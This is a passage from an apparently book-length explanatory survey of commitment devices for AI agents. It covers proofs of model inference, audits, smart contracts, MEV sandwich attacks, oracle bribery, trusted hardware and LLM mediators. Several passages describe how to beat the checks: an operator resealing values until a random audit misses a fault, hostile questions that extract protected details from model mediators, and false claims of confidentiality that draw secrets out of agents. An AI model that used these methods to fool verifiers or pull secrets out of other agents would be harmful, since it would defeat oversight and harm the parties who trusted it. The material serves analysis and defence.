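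| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters (Attestable) | 1 token | 0.019 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

The rows give only a rough comparison because the hardware and security levels differ. The last row is from a company whose prover works directly on 8-bit arithmetic and runs at 53 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. Even the slower specialised systems might suit a mediator that settles one dispute a day, though not an advertising auction that has to finish in milliseconds.

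Proving only a random part of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters into 163 chunks and had the operator seal the values passing between them. The operator then proved the first and last chunks and three others chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. But if one of the other 161 chunks was wrong, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. A 95% chance of catching it would require 160 separate audits of the same fault.

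The random choice also has to come from a source the operator doesn't control. If a formula derives it from the operator's own seals, the operator can keep changing a false value and resealing until the sample misses it. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. The auctioneer with a stack of fake bids had the same advantage, because it could choose what to show after seeing what would help it.

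A valid proof may also be about a slightly different model from the one advertised. Provers usually work on a copy with rounded numbers, and in Lim and Yong's tests the copy's top-ranked next token matched the original's about 85% of the time. The parties would have to agree to be bound by the copy.

Proofs can also cover training, which would help against a trainer who takes bribes to favour one agent, but they require even more computation. Xia and colleagues found that one step of adjusting a model with 7 billion parameters took up to 11,100 times as long with a proof as without one. None of these proofs shows that a model's answer was sensible. If one party's text manipulates a language-model mediator, the operator can still give a valid proof that the model produced the manipulated answer.

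### Monitoring and fines

The alternative to proof is to let the operator act, watch for cheating and punish it. Sun and colleagues noted in 2023 that most working systems relied on this approach because proofs were slow and complicated. In one version, several companies run the same model, and any difference in their answers triggers an investigation. This works if at least one of the companies is honest.

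Suppose cheating gains the operator *g*, monitors catch it with probability *d*, and the fine is *P*. If the operator keeps the gain either way, the fine deters cheating only when

$$dP \ge g.$$

With Lim and Yong's detection rate of 3 in 161, the fine has to be about 54 times the gain. Better monitoring lowers the multiple, but the fine has to exceed the gain even if monitors catch every offence.

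A fixed deposit is a problem when the gain from cheating is usually small but occasionally huge. Suppose an operator can normally steal $1,000, but once in 10,000 transactions can steal $20 million. With perfect monitoring, a deposit of $100,000 would stop the ordinary thefts, but a rational thief would forfeit it to steal the $20 million. A deposit of $20 million would stop both, but leaving it idle would cost $1 million a year at 5% interest. If nobody knows how large the gain could be, as with the fake bids at α = 0, no fixed deposit is sure to be large enough.

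Sun and colleagues cite the April 2023 attack on the Ethereum relay as an example of such a loss, which they put at $20 million. Before releasing any trades, the relay could have checked a proof that the signature really committed the validator to the block. This check would have blocked the attack regardless of the amount at stake.

However, proof doesn't always remove the need for punishment. In Canetti and colleagues' method, a designer who breaks the rule can't produce a valid proof, so the participants know about the breach, but someone still has to make the designer hand over the item or pay damages. Participants can avoid relying on outside enforcement only if the item and the money are held by something that won't release them without a valid proof.

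## Public ledgers and the return of the mediator

A public blockchain can hold both the item and the money if both are digital. Thousands of computers keep copies of one ledger, which records who owns what. They also all run the same programs, called smart contracts. Money paid into a smart contract leaves only under the conditions written in the program. No single party can stop the program or change its result, because the other computers would reject the altered copy.

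### A deposit that removes the temptation to cheat

Mia and Leo each own a digital concert ticket. Each ticket is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other person. If both send their tickets, each ends up with 2, and if both keep them, each has 1. If only one sends, the sender has nothing and the other has 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both keep their tickets.

They can escape it with a smart contract that works as follows:

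1. Mia and Leo each deposit 1.5. If only one of them does, the contract returns the money.
2. Each has until noon on Friday to send their ticket.
3. If only one of them sends, the contract pays that person the other's deposit. Otherwise, both get their deposits back.

| | Leo sends | Leo keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia sends** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Mia keeps** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Sending is now half a unit better whatever the other person does. The payments are the same as in an ordinary contract with a penalty, but Mia and Leo don't need a court to collect the penalty.

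They wouldn't need deposits if both handed their tickets to the contract, which could swap the tickets once both had arrived and return them otherwise. The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma follows the same rule, cooperating only if both players delegate. Deposits are useful when the contract can't carry out the action itself. Sun and colleagues suggest one for the stop-light game, where a driver who sees yellow gains 1 by speeding up. Drivers would obey if they stood to lose a deposit worth more than 1 for disobeying.

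### The case for decentralised devices

Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperative AI relies too much on an honest central mediator. They write that the antitrust cases against Google show the danger of trusting one powerful company to coordinate everyone, even one with a long-term reputation at stake. Letting agents take turns as mediator doesn't remove the risk of collusion. Checking identities is impractical because bots can take on false names more easily than people can, and regulation is too slow for agents that may meet only once. They want researchers to study decentralised commitment devices instead, and to test AI agents on blockchains, where programs already compete for real money.

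The authors had a stake in this conclusion. Xinyuan Sun and Jonathan Passerat-Palmbach worked at Flashbots, which develops software for the market in transaction ordering, and Passerat-Palmbach was also at Imperial College London. Davide Crapis, Barnabé Monnot and Thomas Thiery were at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development. Matt Stephenson was at Pantera Capital, which invests in blockchain businesses. However, most of their examples concern ways to exploit commitment devices, so they were hardly promoting a finished product.

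Sun and colleagues describe the research fairly. The mediators in CoopEval and in Ng and Shen's barter market were the experimenters' own software. But assuming an honest mediator isn't necessarily a mistake. Monderer and Tennenholtz defined their mediator as reliable to work out what a reliable mediator could achieve, which is worth knowing before anyone tries to build one. Sun and colleagues ran no experiment to show that agents do better with a decentralised device.

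### Someone has to choose the order

A larger deposit can make this contract less safe. Suppose Mia and Leo had each deposited 5 instead of 1.5, and Leo sends his ticket. If Mia's transfer misses the noon deadline, he collects her deposit and ends up with 5 instead of 2, so he would pay up to 3 to anyone who could keep her transfer off the ledger until then. With deposits of 1.5, he would have no reason to pay for this, because he would end up with 1.5 instead of 2.

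The party to bribe is the block producer, who chooses and orders the transactions in the next block. Transactions on Ethereum traditionally wait in a public pool, where anyone can read them, until a producer picks them. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing, ordering or inserting transactions. Sun and colleagues treat the block producer as a mediator that can insert its own transactions just before or after other people's.

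The best-known way to do this is the sandwich attack. Many blockchain exchanges are smart contracts that hold a pool of two currencies and set the price by a formula. In a common version, the product of the two amounts has to stay the same. Suppose a pool holds 90 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 110 tokens of some other currency, for a product of 9,900. Ignoring fees, a customer who pays in 10 ether should receive 11 tokens, which leaves 100 ether and 99 tokens. An attacker who sees the order coming can trade on both sides of it:

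| Step | Ether in pool | Tokens in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 110 | – |
| Attacker pays 10 ether | 100 | 99 | 11 tokens |
| Customer pays 10 ether | 110 | 90 | 9 tokens |
| Attacker sells 11 tokens | 98.02 | 101 | 11.98 ether |

The attacker makes 1.98 ether, and the customer gets two fewer tokens. Customers can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If this customer set a minimum of 10.5, the attacker could spend only about 2.2 ether in the first step and would make about 0.5 ether. But a strict minimum also makes the order fail when the price moves for reasons other than an attack.

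*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ether on a token called RATO and received 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, because someone else had bought 319 million just before. That buyer sold the 319 million in the transaction right after the trader's and made about $128.

Nobody broke the exchange's rules in either case. Its program carried out every trade as written, and Ethereum's rules let the block producer choose the order of trades. The ledger has integrity in the strict sense, but a mediator still has discretion over the outcome, as it did when it could decide which driver went first.

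### Measuring MEV

The term comes from *Flash Boys 2.0* (2020), in which Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues described bots competing to get ahead of other traders on blockchain exchanges. They called the profit "miner extractable value" because computers called miners ordered transactions at the time. They also worried about the ledger itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of later research, explains that miners might rewrite past blocks if the profits in those blocks exceeded the cost of producing them again.

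The survey cites an estimate of about $675 million for MEV on Ethereum before September 2022, when validators replaced miners. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) and *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) give more recent counts, the latter from a search of three years of trades on six blockchains. The Ethereum rows below cover attacks on orders in the public pool, except the first, which doesn't distinguish between public and private orders.

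| Period | Blockchain | Sandwich attacks per day | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to September 2024 | Ethereum | Over 4,400 | *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* |
| November to December 2024 | Ethereum | About 1,930 | Mancino and Rezzoli |
| July 2023 to June 2026 | Ethereum | About 1,630 | Heimbach and colleagues |
| July 2023 to June 2026 | Solana | About 25,600 | Heimbach and colleagues |

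These figures depend heavily on method. Heimbach and colleagues count a bot's attacks only if sandwiches make up at least a quarter of its trading. Raising that threshold to a third cuts their Ethereum total from 1.79 million to 0.76 million. The fall in attacks is clearer because the daily count within their own data drops sharply from late 2024. On Solana, attackers made about $345 million after fees over the three years.

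The fall on Ethereum is probably partly due to many traders leaving the public pool. The share of exchange trades that passed through it fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026. Mancino and Rezzoli found that 37% of victims started sending transactions privately within 60 days of their first sandwich, and 54% did so after their seventh. Private transactions go straight to the firms that assemble blocks, so traders who send them no longer have to fear every bot on the network but do have to trust those firms.

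That trust is mostly, though not always, justified. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwich attacks on private Ethereum transactions by seven specialised bots, which probably had a single owner and made only about $255,000 after fees. None of the block-assembling firms, the obvious suspects, had a clearly disproportionate share of the attacks. About two thirds of the successfully attacked transactions, however, had passed through order-flow auctions. These services let other traders see a pending trade and bid to trade immediately after it, then give the customer some of the proceeds.

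Two of these auctions, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, may have leaked more together than either did alone. MEV-Share publishes hints about a trade and a scrambled version of its identifier. MEVBlocker publishes identifiers but mixes in decoys and hides some of the terms. Someone who follows both can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers and look for matches. A match shows that the trade is genuine and may reveal terms that one service was hiding. Among victims whom Heimbach and colleagues could link to any auction, 28% appeared in both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, and 62% appeared in a third service, Blink. The two groups overlap. Blink shows the full trade to approved traders and trusts them not to exploit it. Neither figure proves where the attacker got the information.

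### Searchers, builders, relays and proposers

Finding these profits takes fast computers and specialised software, which most validators don't have. They therefore outsource the work. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks in December 2025 came through MEV-Boost, the program behind the April 2023 relay attack. The path from a user to the ledger now has several stages:

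| Party | What it does | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| User | Sends a transaction, often privately | Builders not to trade on it |
| Searcher | Finds profitable trades and bundles them in a fixed order | Builders not to copy or split the bundle |
| Builder | Assembles a whole block and bids for the next slot on the ledger | Relays to pass on the bid and keep the contents secret |
| Relay | Checks blocks and passes the best bid to the proposer | Proposers to honour what they sign |
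| Proposer | Signs the best bid when its turn comes as validator | Relays to deliver a valid block and make sure the builder pays |

This arrangement spreads MEV profits among validators, because builders bid most of the profit to whichever validator is proposing the block. But it concentrates the power to order transactions. Zhang and colleagues report that no builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, but that two together had 87.7% by September 2024. Heimbach and colleagues' data for November 2025 to April 2026 put the largest builder, Titan, at 47.7% and Quasar at 15%. *Boost+* (2026) puts BuilderNet, a network of operators that assemble blocks inside trusted hardware, at about 25%. Block building has also become concentrated on other blockchains, such as BNB Chain, where two builders produce over 87% of blocks, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026).

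Zhang and colleagues trace much of the early concentration to exclusive order flows, which are streams of transactions sent to only one or a few builders. They identified 75 of these flows, which supplied about 71% of builders' trading revenue. A builder needs exclusive flows to win auctions, but searchers and trading services prefer builders who already win. Titan's market share at first rose and fell with its exclusive revenue but later did not, which suggests that it had become established enough to manage without steady exclusive income. Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating builders from proposers inevitably leads to concentration. Correlations from one market over two years can't establish that, though BNB Chain is a second example.

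Concentration matters most for transactions that can't wait. If Titan wanted to keep Mia's ticket transfer off the ledger and each block went to a builder at random, its chance of building all ten blocks in a two-minute window would be about 0.06%. If the three largest groups colluded, their chance would be about 25%. Their chance of building every block for an hour would be practically zero. A contract with a deadline of several days is therefore fairly safe from builders, but they can still threaten a trade whose price will be out of date in seconds.

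### Building the separation into Ethereum

Ethereum's developers plan to remove the need for relays. D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7732*, propose to make the exchange between builder and proposer part of Ethereum's own rules. Monnot, one of Sun's co-authors, also worked on this proposal. Each 12-second slot would run as follows:

1. Builders, who have deposited money in advance, sign bids. Each bid contains a price and a code that commits the builder to the exact contents of a block.
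2. The proposer publishes a block containing one bid, and validators vote on it within the first three seconds.
3. The builder publishes the contents by the sixth second.
4. A committee of 512 validators, chosen at random, reports whether the contents arrived on time.

The payment comes out of the builder's deposit. If validators with at least 60% of the slot's voting weight supported the proposer's block in time, the proposer gets paid even if the builder never publishes the contents. The builder is also protected, because it can wait for the votes before revealing anything, and no other contents can replace its own in that slot. The brothers who attacked the relay saw a block's contents by returning a defective signature, but under the new rules no relay would hold the contents. A group that controlled consecutive blocks and more than 20% of all the money staked by validators could still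 throw out a builder's block and make the builder pay.

The proposal also lets a builder withhold a block after committing to pay for it. Suppose a builder bids 1 ether for a block that includes its own trade, from which it expects to make 1.2 ether. The trade depends on prices at an outside exchange, and before the builder has to publish, the price moves so far that the trade would lose 0.5 ether. Publishing would now cost the builder 1.5 ether and withholding the block would cost 1, so it withholds the block, and everyone else's transactions in it have to wait. D'Amato and colleagues call this the free option problem. They acknowledge simulations suggesting that it could happen noticeably often, and mention variable penalties as a possible remedy.

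Relays might also survive. *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem*, an essay in favour of the proposal, concedes that the change can't completely remove the incentive to use them. The deposit may be one reason to use them. The minimum is only 1 ether, but the deposit also has to cover any bid that the rules enforce, so a builder that wants to offer 50 ether needs more than 50 on deposit. The proposal lets builders promise payment by other means instead, but the proposer then has to trust someone again. *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam*, by the Ethereum software team Sigma Prime, objects that the deposit makes it harder for newcomers to enter an already concentrated market.

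With these changes, builders would still read private transactions and decide which transactions go where in a block. In the public discussion of *EIP-7732*, one participant asked whether the proposal would merely move the existing market inside Ethereum. The reply was that the problem it aims to fix is "the existence of a forced trusted player", meaning the relay.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value*, argue that moving the block auction from relays into the protocol would make concentration much worse. In their simulations, the Gini coefficient of profits, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one party earns nearly everything, rises from 0.17 to 0.84. But they compare the proposal with a system in which validators build their own blocks, which few still do, so the simulation is better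 evidence against auctioning blocks at all than against moving the auction.

The change is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam. In April 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* described this part as trickier to build than expected. Glamsterdam went live on the Sepolia test network on 6 October, but the Foundation postponed the next test, on the Hoodi network, four days before it was due (Ethereum Foundation, *Protocol Announcements*). The Hoodi test was rescheduled for 15 December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*). When the Foundation announced the Sepolia test in September, it had not chosen a date for the main network.

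The main feature of the following upgrade, Hegotá, is FOCIL, which deals with builders who leave transactions out. Several validators list transactions they have seen waiting, and the other validators refuse to support a block that omits listed transactions without good reason. This would make it harder to block Mia's transfer, but a builder could still sandwich a trade it was forced to include.

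### Hiding transactions until the order is fixed

A rule for ordering transactions would take away the builder's discretion. The blockchain Tron orders them by time of arrival, which is claimed to prevent about 98% of front-running. But Heimbach and colleagues found 38,567 sandwich attacks there, apparently by bots with faster connections that saw a trade in the public pool and got their own to the block producer first. A rule about arrival times is also hard to check, because messages reach different computers in different orders.

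Encryption can prevent sandwich attacks because a builder can't plan one around a trade it can't read. Users encrypt their transactions, the builder fixes their order, and a committee of key-holders then decrypts them. Committee members hold shares of the key, as in Shamir's secret sharing, so if enough of them collude, they can read transactions early without leaving a trace on the ledger. If decryption requires seven of ten members, everyone's transactions stop when four go offline. Requiring nine makes collusion harder, but then transactions stop when only two go offline.

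Users could avoid the committee by sealing their own transactions and opening them later, but someone who didn't like how prices had moved could refuse to open theirs. Sealed-bid auctions have the same problem, which is why their designers had to add deposits. Encryption is further from adoption on Ethereum than separation is. It is not among the main features the Foundation has announced for Glamsterdam, and Hegotá's main feature is FOCIL.

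Most encryption schemes would also leave attackers some information, because they don't hide when a transaction was sent or how large it is. About 92% of the attacks on private Ethereum transactions made a profit before fees, although the attackers seem to have had incomplete information. On the blockchain Base, Heimbach and colleagues found victims so predictable that a bot didn't need to see their orders, so encryption wouldn't have protected them. One group of automated traders bought the same token every five or six blocks without setting a minimum amount to receive, and bots sandwiched 284 of their trades.

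### Secrets and facts from outside the ledger

The ticket swap suits a ledger because the tickets and the money are both on it and neither side has anything to hide. A mediator that collects private reports is much harder to replace. Anyone can read what people send to an ordinary smart contract, so two countries that reported their military strength to it would reveal it to each other. This openness also makes side-contract attacks possible, because bidders can prove to their rivals that they have bound themselves. Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can keep some information off the ledger, but whoever produces a proof about several people's secrets usually has to know those secrets, unless the parties compute the proof jointly.

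A contract also can't check facts about the outside world. The deposit in the stop-light game works only if the contract receives a report of how each car drove. Sun and colleagues point out that a driver whose car had learned to mistake yellow for green would do better than an honest driver, and that an owner might modify a car to make that mistake. The contract would then execute as written, but on false information. Services that report outside facts to a blockchain are called oracles, and a contract that relies on a single oracle again depends on a mediator that can be bribed.

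Using several oracles makes bribery more expensive, but perhaps not expensive enough to prevent it. Suppose a contract worth 100 depends on the answer of five reporters. Each deposits 10, the majority's answer counts as true, and anyone who disagrees with it loses their deposit. Someone who would win the 100 if the majority lied can offer three reporters 11 each, which more than covers the deposit each would lose if the plan failed. If all three accept, they keep both their deposits and the bribes, while the two honest reporters lose their deposits. The briber pays 33 and collects 100, and every computer on the network still verifies that the contract ran correctly.

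## Trusted hardware as the mediator

A smart contract can't keep its data private, because thousands of computers have to read whatever it works with. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a single processor, designed so that the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs in it. If that protection works, a central mediator is safe to use again, because its operator never sees the clients' reports and can't change the rule. The Ethereum block builders in BuilderNet already rely on TEEs. A TEE is also the obvious way to build the secure box in which DiGiovanni and Clifton imagined AI agents inspecting each other.

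### How attestation works

The processor encrypts what the sealed program keeps in memory and stops the machine's other software, including its operating system, from reaching it. A user in another country still needs to know which program is running. The hardware therefore produces attestations, which are signed statements identifying the program. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the usual procedure:

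1. The user sends the machine a new random number.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the hardware protects.
3. The user checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the program they expect. The random number shows that the statement is new.
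4. The user sends their private data, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read it.

If ITG had run its dark pool this way, any live feed of clients' orders to its secret trading desk would have had to be part of the program, where clients could have found it. But an attestation only identifies a program, so someone still has to read the code and decide whether it is fair.

A TEE could also repair the second-price auction by preventing the auctioneer from seeing the bids or inventing a price after they came in. The auctioneer could still enter a fake bid, but the program would open every bid, so the auction wouldn't need Ferreira and Weinberg's deposits.

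TEEs are also faster than secure multiparty computation, which takes about five minutes to produce a single token from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Duddu and He cite tests in which running a program in a TEE slowed it by less than 7%.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

An inventor who wants an investor's money has to explain the invention. Once the investor understands it, they can use it without paying, and the inventor can't take the knowledge back. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow identified this disclosure paradox around 1960. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), whose name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement), proposes to solve it with AI agents in a TEE.

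The inventor and the investor each load an agent into the hardware, and the investor gives theirs a budget. The inventor's agent reveals the full invention, the investor's agent judges what it is worth, and the two agents negotiate a price. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the program erases the whole exchange.

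Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with investment and $2 million if the inventor develops it alone:

| | Inventor gets ($ million) | Investor gets ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventor discloses nothing** | 2 | 0 |
| **Inventor discloses, investor takes the idea** | 0 | 10 |
| **Agents negotiate in secure hardware** | 6 | 4 |
| **The same, but the hardware is safe only for secrets worth up to 5** | 4 | 2 |

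Without the device, an inventor who expects the second row chooses the first. With it, the agents have $8 million to gain from a deal and split it equally, so the inventor gets $6 million. In general, if the invention is worth ω with investment and the inventor could get a fraction α<sub>0</sub> of that alone, the price is

$$P = \theta\omega, \qquad \theta = \frac{1+\alpha_0}{2}.$$

The equal split is an assumption about bargaining, and a better negotiator might get more. The investor's agent must also judge what the invention is worth, and Stephenson and colleagues allow for random errors in its offers. The inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low, so half of the deals fail however small the errors are. An investor whose agent makes only small errors could avoid this by offering slightly more. The budget limits overpayment. If inventions are worth between 0 and 1 and the inventor's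 share is 60%, the investor gains on average as long as errors stay below 0.4 without a budget limit, or 0.6 with one.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reveal selected facts about an invention without special hardware, but the investor has to know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, since rivals may save years of work by learning that something is possible.

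### When the hardware can fail

To guard against a breach, Stephenson and colleagues would divide the secret among TEEs run by different providers, so that *k* of them have to collude to read it. Suppose the colluders share the value ω if nobody detects them, and each pays a penalty *C* if someone does. With *p<sub>k</sub>* as the chance of detection, collusion is unprofitable if

$$(1-p_k)\frac{\omega}{k} \le p_k C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \omega \le \Phi = \frac{k\,p_k}{1-p_k}\,C.$$

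An inventor whose idea is worth more than Φ should disclose only a part worth Φ. The last row of the table shows this for a Φ of $5 million. The inventor gets $3 million for the half they disclose and another $1 million from developing the rest alone. This assumes that half an invention is worth half as much as the whole.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate Φ for five cloud companies, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They assume that a breach at one company has a 0.5% chance of being detected and that larger conspiracies are much easier to detect, which gives a 4.4% chance of catching three companies. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion per company, its share of the value of all future confidential computing business. This makes Φ about $1 billion.

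They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends heavily on them. If a conspiracy is no easier to detect than three separate breaches, Φ falls to about $340 million. They also set the penalty on the assumption that the company itself is the thief. If the thieves were three technicians who each stood to lose $1 million, Φ would be about $138,000, or zero if their breach left no trace.

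### How agents respond to attestation

The inventor benefits from the device only if their agent is willing to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, first tested the idea in a relationship-matching app, but the results were too hard to score reliably. They then used the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. They expected confidential negotiation to help, but the language models that had it formed fewer and weaker alliances than those without it, possibly because they didn't recognise that they could speak safely.

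To test this, Bottazzi and Park had ten language models act as an inventor's agent and answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. They ran each combination five times under four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much every answer revealed, including its own, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

| Information given to the agent | Mean disclosure |
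|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation passes | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation fails | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half, and a passing attestation added very little to that on average. The effect of a passing attestation varied widely between models, with seven disclosing more and three disclosing less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16. After a failing attestation, all ten models disclosed less, by between 40% and 99%.

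Agents therefore react to a warning but don't reliably recognise evidence of safety. This could waste the device's benefits, since a deal may fail if the inventor's agent stays silent. Outside the device, someone who wants an agent's secrets can also get more of them by claiming that the conversation is protected.

The experiment used no real hardware. The "attestation" was a software tool that returned "true" or "false", with no signature for the agent to check, so an agent that disbelieved the attestation was correct. Bottazzi and Park argue that real hardware would make little difference, because a language model learns about its surroundings only from the text it receives. They also point out that nobody outside a real TEE could have read the answers to score them. A harder problem is that disclosure measures belief only indirectly. A model may trust the hardware and still withhold information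 because it thinks good negotiators do.

The inventor doesn't have to leave this judgement to the agent. Ordinary software can check the signature before loading the secret into the hardware, and the inventor can then instruct the agent to disclose everything. The experiment didn't test whether agents would follow that instruction more consistently.

### A language model as the trusted third party

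In the NDAI model, each side has its own agent. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides instead use a single model as their trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what they may submit and what it may output. For example, two research groups could submit descriptions of their unpublished projects and learn only whether any of them overlap. A conventional program for this would be very hard to write because no formula defines when two projects overlap.

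Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, make three assumptions:

- The model is stateless, so it retains nothing from one use to the next.
- The system around it enforces fixed limits on what goes in and out, and the parties can verify them.
- The model is capable of the task and trustworthy, meaning that it behaves as all the parties expect.

They acknowledge that developers can achieve each of these only in part, and that the resulting guarantees are "heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography. A TEE can help with the first two. The third is harder because an attestation can prove which model ran, but not that the model has no hidden bias towards one party. The parties can inspect the model fully only if its parameters are public, and then anyone can experiment on a copy until they find a submission that fools it.

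In their own test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when checking whether colourings of small networks gave connected points different colours. That model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It was better at writing code to do the check, which suggests leaving exact tasks to ordinary programs.

Strictly limiting the output protects secrets better than relying on the model to withhold them. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, whatever the model has read. But if one millionaire could compare many different amounts with the other's fixed 32-bit number, 32 answers would reveal it exactly. A stateless model has no record of earlier questions, so another part of the system has to count them.

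Duddu and He built a system of this kind using Intel and Nvidia hardware and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, a party supplied a document and marked the details to hide, and the others asked questions about it. Two other tasks were comparing several parties' private lists and searching a private database. Without extra defences, the models revealed protected details in 49% to 100% of their answers to hostile questions. The hardware worked as intended, but it only kept the operator out and did not stop the models from revealing details in their answers.

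Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. This cut the leaks to at most 4%. The check took about 9 seconds and a rewrite another 29, compared with 2 or 3 seconds for the original answer. Accuracy changed little in most cases, though one model became clearly worse at comparing lists.

A leak rate of 4% is still high for a mediator that answers many questions. If each hostile question has an independent 4% chance of causing a leak, 25 of them have a 64% chance of causing at least one. The tests for paraphrased leaks may also have been too lenient, because the same model, Qwen3-8B, both checked the answers for leaks and judged the tests.

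The operator can also learn something from outside the sealed area. In the database task, someone who saw which records the program fetched could identify a relevant one 63% of the time. Duddu and He reduced this to 5% by having the program read every record for every question, but they consider this too slow for databases of more than about 100,000 records.

### Committing to forget

The NDAI device is useful because it can erase what an agent has learned, which people can't do on purpose. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) treat this ability as a commitment device in its own right. They imagine that a player can take a pill to forget chosen information, and that the other players can see them take it. For software agents, a TEE could serve as the pill.

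In an example they credit to Wei Dai, a shop sells a product to the same customer on two consecutive days. The customer values it at the same amount each day, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The shop doesn't know this amount but can learn about it from what the customer does on the first day:

| | First-day price | Second-day price | Shop's average income | Customer's average gain |
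|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop remembers** | $30 | $60 after a sale, otherwise $30 | $45 | $32.50 |
| **Shop forgets** | $50 | $50 | $50 | $25 |

If the shop remembers, buying on the first day doubles the price on the second. Customers who value the product at less than $60 therefore wait, and the shop has to start with a low price to sell anything on the first day. A shop that is sure to forget can charge $50 on both days and earn more. The customer loses more than the shop gains, so a device that makes forgetting credible doesn't necessarily benefit everyone.

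Forgetting can also help in bargaining. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a carpet that the seller values at $2,000. The buyer offers $4,000, the seller asks for $10,000, and each waits for the other to give in. A buyer who keeps forgetting how long they have waited can't be worn down. Schlegel and Sun describe an equilibrium in which the seller recognises this and accepts $4,000. The advantage goes to the player who can bind themselves, as it does when bidders install programs before an auction.

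Other uses are more cooperative. Military inspectors could verify an army's strength and then forget its weak points, and a mediator could use a buyer's deadline to improve one deal without retaining it for later deals. The information-fiduciary experiment had no such protection against retaining information.

A program can credibly forget information only if no copy survives elsewhere. A shop's program could erase a sale that still appears in the shop's bank records. The hardware must also stop its owner from restoring the machine to an earlier state. Shumailov and colleagues noted that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that nothing remained after a computation, so operators had to take precautions such as switching the machine off and on.

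### Trusting the chip maker

An attestation relies on the manufacturer's signature, so a manufacturer that certified a fake chip, whether by mistake, for money or under government orders, could defeat every check that users make. Users also depend on the manufacturer's engineering, which outsiders may have trouble examining. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found public code for only one component of Nvidia's system and had to piece together the rest from scattered documents, experiments and, in places, informed guesses.

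The record gives users reason for caution. According to *SGX.fail*, researchers had already demonstrated hardware attacks against almost every type of TEE in use. In 2024 a team broke AMD's protections with equipment that cost $10, as SecurityWeek reports. AMD and Intel issued fixes, but three new attacks followed in the autumn of 2025:

| Attack | What it broke | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV | Under €50 |
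| WireTap | Intel's SGX, including the keys that sign attestations | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on newer servers, and attestation for Nvidia's chips | Under $1,000 |

All three attacks require physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. These requirements rule out most hackers but not the machine's owner, whom a TEE is supposed to keep out.

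The loss of the signing keys matters most for a mediator. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could pose as genuine Intel hardware while running the program unprotected and reading its data. Users would see a valid attestation, as they would from an honest operator, so this is a safe deviation.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed how this affects working systems. On BuilderNet, a dishonest operator could have read confidential information and traded ahead of users without detection. A dishonest operator of a language-model service could present the attestation of an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own and run the service with no protection. On Secret, a blockchain for confidential smart contracts, all the validators held the same master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network. These were demonstrations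 by researchers, not thefts. But KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says it leaves no trace, so a lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that none had happened.

### The manufacturers' response

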